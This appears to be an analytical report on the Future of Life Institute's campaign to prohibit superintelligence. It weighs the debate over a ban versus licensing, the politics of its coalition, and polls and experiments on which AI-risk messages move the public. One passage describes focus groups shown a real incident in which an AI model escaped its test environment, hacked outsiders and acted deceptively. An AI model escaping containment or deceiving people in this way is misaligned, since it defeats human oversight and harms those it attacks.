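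The most surprising signatory is Meredith Whittaker of Signal, who criticized extinction warnings as a "ghost story" in 2023 and has now endorsed a document that calls for prohibiting superintelligence. Her endorsement is the best evidence in either list that critics of extinction warnings will work with the people who issue them. It doesn't show that she changed her mind about extinction, since she could agree with all 33 principles and still think the danger remote.

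Another critic, Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money flowing to opposing AI camps had polarized policymakers when the technology's effects on civil rights needed more attention. Marc Rotenberg, who founded the center, has an entry on the New Orleans conference page.

The Declaration's website now lists 908 individuals and 313 organizations as signatories, including Suleyman, who hadn't signed the Statement. Another Ekō petition page, *Pro Human Declaration*, set a target of one million signatures from the public.

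### Could anyone enforce the prohibition?

Dean Ball has made the most detailed case against the Statement. He was the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, then moved to a think tank before debating Tegmark on The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reports that he has since joined OpenAI.

Ball called both the ban and the idea of superintelligence "nebulous". Legislators would have to define superintelligence in a statute, and he thought many plausible definitions would also cover systems people want, such as an AI that has largely solved mathematics, codes better than any human and speeds up AI research. He expected such a system by roughly 2030 and didn't think it would pose the risks Tegmark feared. In practice, he said, lawmakers would simply pick some future model and decide it was "too scary".

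Tegmark replied that the law needn't mention superintelligence. Companies would have to satisfy independent experts that a powerful system was safe and would stay under control. He compared this to medicine, where regulators make the company look for side effects of every kind rather than write a separate ban for each possible birth defect.

Ball correctly pointed out that Tegmark's version is a licensing regime, not a ban. Licensing avoids the problem of definition, though somebody would still have to decide how much evidence of control is enough. But drug regulators don't ask whether the public wants a drug, so Tegmark's version leaves out the "strong public buy-in" that protects signatories whose main concern is work or dignity.

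The blogger Scott Alexander defended the Statement by arguing that people can declare what they value first and work out a plan later. Tegmark made a similar point about child labor, which campaigners wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that child labor laws are far easier to implement. He also told Alexander that he objected to the "until proven safe" part, and would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply said never to build superintelligence. He didn't see how existing research could continue under that condition. Alexander's defense is good enough for a petition, but whoever writes the law would still have to work out how research could continue.

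### The fear of a cartel

Ball also objected that a ban could concentrate power. He argued that nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least big parts of one. Under a ban, only an approved group could do that, and it might become "a global governmental cartel". Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. Sacks was ruder, blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. His charge is about motives and doesn't answer the Statement.

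Mowshowitz, who signed, replied that the critics offer only two choices, a race to superintelligence or a global body with unchecked power, and that opposing the first doesn't commit anyone to the second. He also reports the argument that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralizing power. This argument works for products sold openly in one country but less well for a project that a rival government could hide. Ball's worry about power is strongest for hidden projects, because checking on them would require inspectors with authority across borders.

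Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, published three days after the Statement, drew the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty, arguing that "if ASI [artificial superintelligence] is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it". It proposes building a good superintelligence to guard against bad ones. But that assumes somebody knows how to build a good one, which scientists would have to establish to meet the Statement's first condition.

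Tristan Harris, a signatory who runs the Center for Humane Technology, argued that coordination is possible, citing an agreement between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The agreement is a helpful precedent but a fairly easy case, since neither country had to give up a profitable industry.

### Could the alliance hold together?

The Philadelphia Inquirer observed that the movement's new allies "don't necessarily share" its most extreme fears. The best reply came from Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, who told Nguyen that her union could have pushed for child safety alone. But lawmakers, she said, would be much more nervous if it arrived with other unions, religious groups and some conservatives. She helped draft the Declaration and called the alliance a "key demanding coalition". On this view, the allies don't need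 to share the same fears, because they give each other political weight.

That works as long as everyone keeps pushing for the whole list. A teachers' union that won a good law on chatbots might reasonably call it a victory and move on to other issues, leaving FLI to fight for the prohibition with fewer allies. FLI has made this more likely by putting so much of its money and drafting into child safety.

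The allies may also split when they try to turn their principles into bills. The Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies can both agree that people should share AI's benefits broadly, but a bill would have to specify whether that means taxes, wages or something else. Javorsky answered with a refrain she kept hearing in New Orleans: "We will not have the luxury of debating all of those other issues" if this one goes wrong. This is Tegmark's asteroid argument again, and it will hold the alliance together only to the extent that its members believe the threat is real. FLI's children's bill is apparently not yet before any legislature, so the allies haven't had to fight over its wording.

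### From superintelligence to self-improvement

FLI's demands became more specific in the autumn of 2026. During the opening week of the UN General Assembly, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Aguirre (2026) responded on 24 September in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. He called on every country to license AI systems both before development and before release, to make companies liable for harm and executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to bar companies that can't meet basic safety requirements from their markets. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement", where AI helps build better versions of itself.

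The two messages appear as close together here as in the Declaration. Aguirre wrote that AI products were "escaping containment and committing crimes", and a few lines later that parents feared for their children's futures "and even their lives". The demand for a license before development would also cover systems that companies use only internally, which FLI's children's bill does not cover.

Recursive self-improvement is a more practical target than superintelligence, since an inspector could look for it in a company's research today. Ball's problem still applies, though. In New Orleans, Aguirre had said that models such as Claude could already write and improve their own code, according to Richardson, in *Keep the Future Human*. A rule would therefore have to separate forbidden self-improvement from ordinary programming help. A halt to self-improvement would also affect the companies immediately,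 whereas in 2025 Mowshowitz could tell people who thought superintelligence was far away that prohibiting it would barely affect AI development for years.

In November, FLI's head of US policy responded to the Senate midterm results with *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026). FLI could claim the results as a win for its movement, but it couldn't campaign in the elections because its tax status bars it from endorsing candidates. On 18 November FLI published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Its website lists a Pro-Human Assembly among its projects for the year, along with the Declaration and the Protect What's Human ads.

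Aguirre also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate body of more than 50 organizations that plans to coordinate policy work and develop campaign messages. Joining it is a better sign of readiness to lobby than signing a declaration. But the coalition's stated aim is for AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair", which an organization could support without wanting to prohibit superintelligence.

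## Polls and experiments on which messages move people

FLI has published two national polls on its demands, and majorities supported them in both. Unlike a statement, which people choose to sign, a poll also reaches people who have never thought about superintelligence. But neither poll can show whether hearing about present AI harms changes what people think about superintelligence, or the reverse, because that takes an experiment.

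### FLI's two polls

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the first poll alongside the Superintelligence Statement. Its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of American adults wanted companies either to wait for proof that superhuman AI was safe and controllable or never to build it. According to *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* in Transformer, a news site whose publisher receives money from FLI, 30% said "never" and 34% wanted confirmation of safety first.

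The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to the firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that would far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. They were told that Meta and OpenAI intended to build such systems, that many researchers thought they could arrive within months or even weeks of expert-level AI, and that supporters promised enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. The description is reasonably balanced, but the 64% had just read a short briefing, which most Americans have not.

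In Hardin's launch release, Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted from 100% the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible". The other 95% include about 11% who would let companies build superhuman AI through normal business processes and 16% whose views the pollster classed as ambiguous.

The poll also asked which of six risks were good reasons not to build superhuman AI. None concerned children or deepfakes. Extinction and loss of control ranked highest at 66% each, but the lowest risk got 61%, so the order means little. A similar share, 67%, called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to build it, since people readily agree that a reason is good when they don't have to weigh it against anything.

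FLI's second poll, conducted on 19 and 20 February 2026, tested the principles of the Pro-Human AI Declaration on 1,004 likely voters and had a margin of error of 4.7 points. FLI's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence on the Declaration's terms and that 73% favored protecting children and relationships. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the questions, published in FLI's *AI Principles* (2026), had different formats.

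The 69% comes from a question that asked voters to agree or disagree with a single principle. 45% of respondents agreed strongly, 24% agreed somewhat, 24% were not sure and 9% disagreed. The question neither defined superintelligence nor gave an argument against the ban. It came after eight other questions about how society should control and govern AI, which may have influenced the answers.

The 73% comes from a choice between two sets of statements. The first was that AI should not replace family, friends, faith and community, that children need extra protection, and that companies should test and label chatbots. The second was that people should be free to use AI as a tutor, coach or companion, and that strict limits on attachment would block useful tools. A parent who wanted chatbots tested but liked the idea of an AI tutor had to choose one set or answer "not sure".

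A fairer comparison is with the principles about children that voters rated in the agree-or-disagree format. 77% agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment, and 74% wanted safety tests for chatbots before release. The prohibition on superintelligence was also popular, but somewhat less so than these rules. In the same month, Tegmark told the Canadian committee that child safety had about 95% support in both parties, nearly 20 points more than in FLI's own poll.

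### How the alternative changes the answer

A ban can look much more popular when the only alternative is no rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) showed this in a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 (margin of error 4.2 points). The institute describes its research as independent, though the title could suggest advocacy.

When voters had to choose between banning new data centers in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific regulation, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose the data centers. The institute then kept the wording of the ban and changed the alternative to data centers with safeguards on the AI systems. Support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred the data centers. The safeguards included both safety rules and job protections such as retraining, so the 19-point fall doesn't show which part of the package persuaded people.

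A similar test in the same survey is more relevant to FLI because it included a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than existing systems. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safeguards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The safeguards had to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control, according to the full wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). Voters who rejected the ban may therefore have worried about catastrophe and thought the safeguards would prevent it.

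Yet 82% of the same sample agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. So 82%, 63% or 21% of these voters supported something like FLI's demand, depending on the question. The ban was only loosely similar, because it covered any system stronger than today's, which is closer to the pause letter than to the Superintelligence Statement. Still, FLI's 69% is better evidence that voters reject an unregulated race than that they would prefer prohibition to strict licensing.

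### Do extinction headlines make present harms seem smaller?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on 10,800 people. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three experiments in 2024: Study 1 in February with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans.

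Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read about present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in tone. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how significant their impact would be.

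The table gives the main effects of the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale. A dash means the study didn't use that measure.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
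| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The researchers corrected for the number of tests, because with so many, some results will look significant by chance. Three effects in the table remain significant: the two increases for existential harm and the +0.18 for present harms in Study 1. Study 3 also measured capability on a ten-point scale, and neither effect on that scale was significant after correction.

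The 0.42-point fall in Study 2 is the only result that favors the distraction claim, and it narrowly misses significance after correction (adjusted P = 0.051). A fall that size would matter if it were real, but it didn't recur in Study 3, which had more participants and whose figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. The headlines made existential harm seem more possible, but there was no consistent sign that they made people care less about present harms.

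This is good evidence about the public, but the critics in 2023 were mostly worried about regulators and public debate, where attention may be scarcer. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The experiments also measured reactions straight after reading, not any effect of years of coverage.

FLI's strategy depends more on the reverse effect, whether news about present harms makes people take extinction more seriously. Hoes and Gilardi don't report a coefficient for this in the article, but they showed one group headlines about present harms and put their data online, so another researcher could calculate it.

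Only one of the increases in concern about present harms remained significant after the correction. Mowshowitz therefore went too far in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* when he took the results to show that extinction warnings clearly increase this concern. He also praised Narayanan, who had criticized the pause letter in 2023, for publicly changing his mind.

Mowshowitz suspects instead that campaigns on AI ethics have hurt efforts to warn about extinction. He argues that they have made "safety" such an unwelcome word to the US administration and many in Congress that it is hard to get them to listen to these warnings. He bases this on his own impression of Washington. If he is right, the problem should be worst for issues that divide the parties, and FLI has mostly campaigned on those that don't, such as children's safety.

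### Which message would make people act?

People who worry about AI don't necessarily contact their legislators. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey ran on 20 and 21 October 2025 and ended the day before FLI released the Superintelligence Statement.

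The survey tested 18 messages of similar length, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly, as many did with the list of reasons in FLI's first poll.

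Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also did very well and varied least in their scores. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk scored lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics". This slightly overstates their results, since the theme came last or second to last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

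The method only ranks messages against each other, so someone who kept choosing an extinction message as the least compelling may still have found it alarming. Without a control group, the results can't show whether any message changed anyone's mind. Respondents also had to choose between messages that FLI often uses together.

Each theme was represented by only three messages. One about an AI therapist that made a user doubt reality lowered the average for mental health, and better-written messages about extinction might have scored higher. A top-ranked theme also doesn't necessarily lead people to act. In focus groups, people who cared a great deal about jobs rarely connected the problem with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

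Mass death is as grim a subject as extinction, so the result for weapons may mean that people have less trouble with the scale of a disaster than with picturing how AI would cause it.

Trippenbach and Scala, who co-wrote the paper, work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk and has endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last. But they argue that campaigners should begin with nearer harms and then push for testing, audits and liability rules that could also help against catastrophe. They admit that such campaigns could stop at shallow measures such as age restrictions on chatbots. FLI's two television ads came out three months later and were about work and children, though there is no evidence that FLI was following their advice.

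### Present harms first, catastrophe second

The message-testing firm Engagious tested the trust strategy directly, with a call for regulation at the end. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part.

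The script began with jobs, data centers, harm to children and privacy. In the first round, it then cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei that AI could cause a catastrophe. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing but conservatives did not, even though the script had started with present harms.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a real incident in which an AI model had escaped its test environment, hacked outsiders and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer dismissed the future risks as fearmongering.

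The incident probably helped, but Engagious changed other things at the same time. In the new script, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. Engagious never tried putting catastrophe first, so it's unclear whether the order mattered. A vivid incident might have worked just as well in the opening minute. The summary omits the number of participants, the dial scores, and who paid for the research.

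Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch" and stronger export controls on chips. Conservatives liked these specific measures better than "more regulation" in general. Campaigners may not need the extinction warning to win support for rules like these. But the six policies didn't include a ban on superintelligence, and people who don't fear superintelligence probably have less reason to support one.

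### An hour on extinction at Harvard

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case for extinction risk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 without first discussing children or jobs. He spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes.

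Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers that 89 of roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The change was smaller than that suggests, because attendees chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved up by only one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

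People who knew less beforehand changed their estimates more. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. These groups are tiny, but the pattern suggests an extinction warning can persuade newcomers willing to listen to it for an hour.

These people were unusual because they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% already agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Some may have given the answer they thought the organizers wanted, although the survey was anonymous. The study had no comparison group and no later survey to check whether the change lasted. Soares was the speaker, a co-author of the study and a leading advocate of the view he was measuring.

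The Harvard result is compatible with extinction ranking last in the message test. Trippenbach and colleagues asked a broad sample which short message would be most likely to make them act, while Kestin and Soares asked a self-selected audience what it believed after a long argument. FLI might therefore use extinction warnings in podcasts and talks but not in 60-second ads, which is close to what it did in 2026.

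### FLI's campaigns remain untested

None of these studies measured the effect of FLI's own campaigns. The closest evidence comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, who found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the pause letter and other prominent warnings, while searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news reports of deaths linked to chatbots. But the pause letter didn't contain the word "extinction", so its readers had no particular reason to search for that term. People also search for news about a death because it has just happened, so the jump is weak evidence of what they want from a legislature.

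Because FLI launched Protect What's Human in only five states, it could have measured the campaign's effect by polling people there and in similar states before and after the ads ran, asking about both chatbots and superintelligence. If viewers of an ad about children had also become more worried about superintelligence, that would have been the first direct evidence that FLI's present-harm messages help its extinction warning. No such poll appears to be public.
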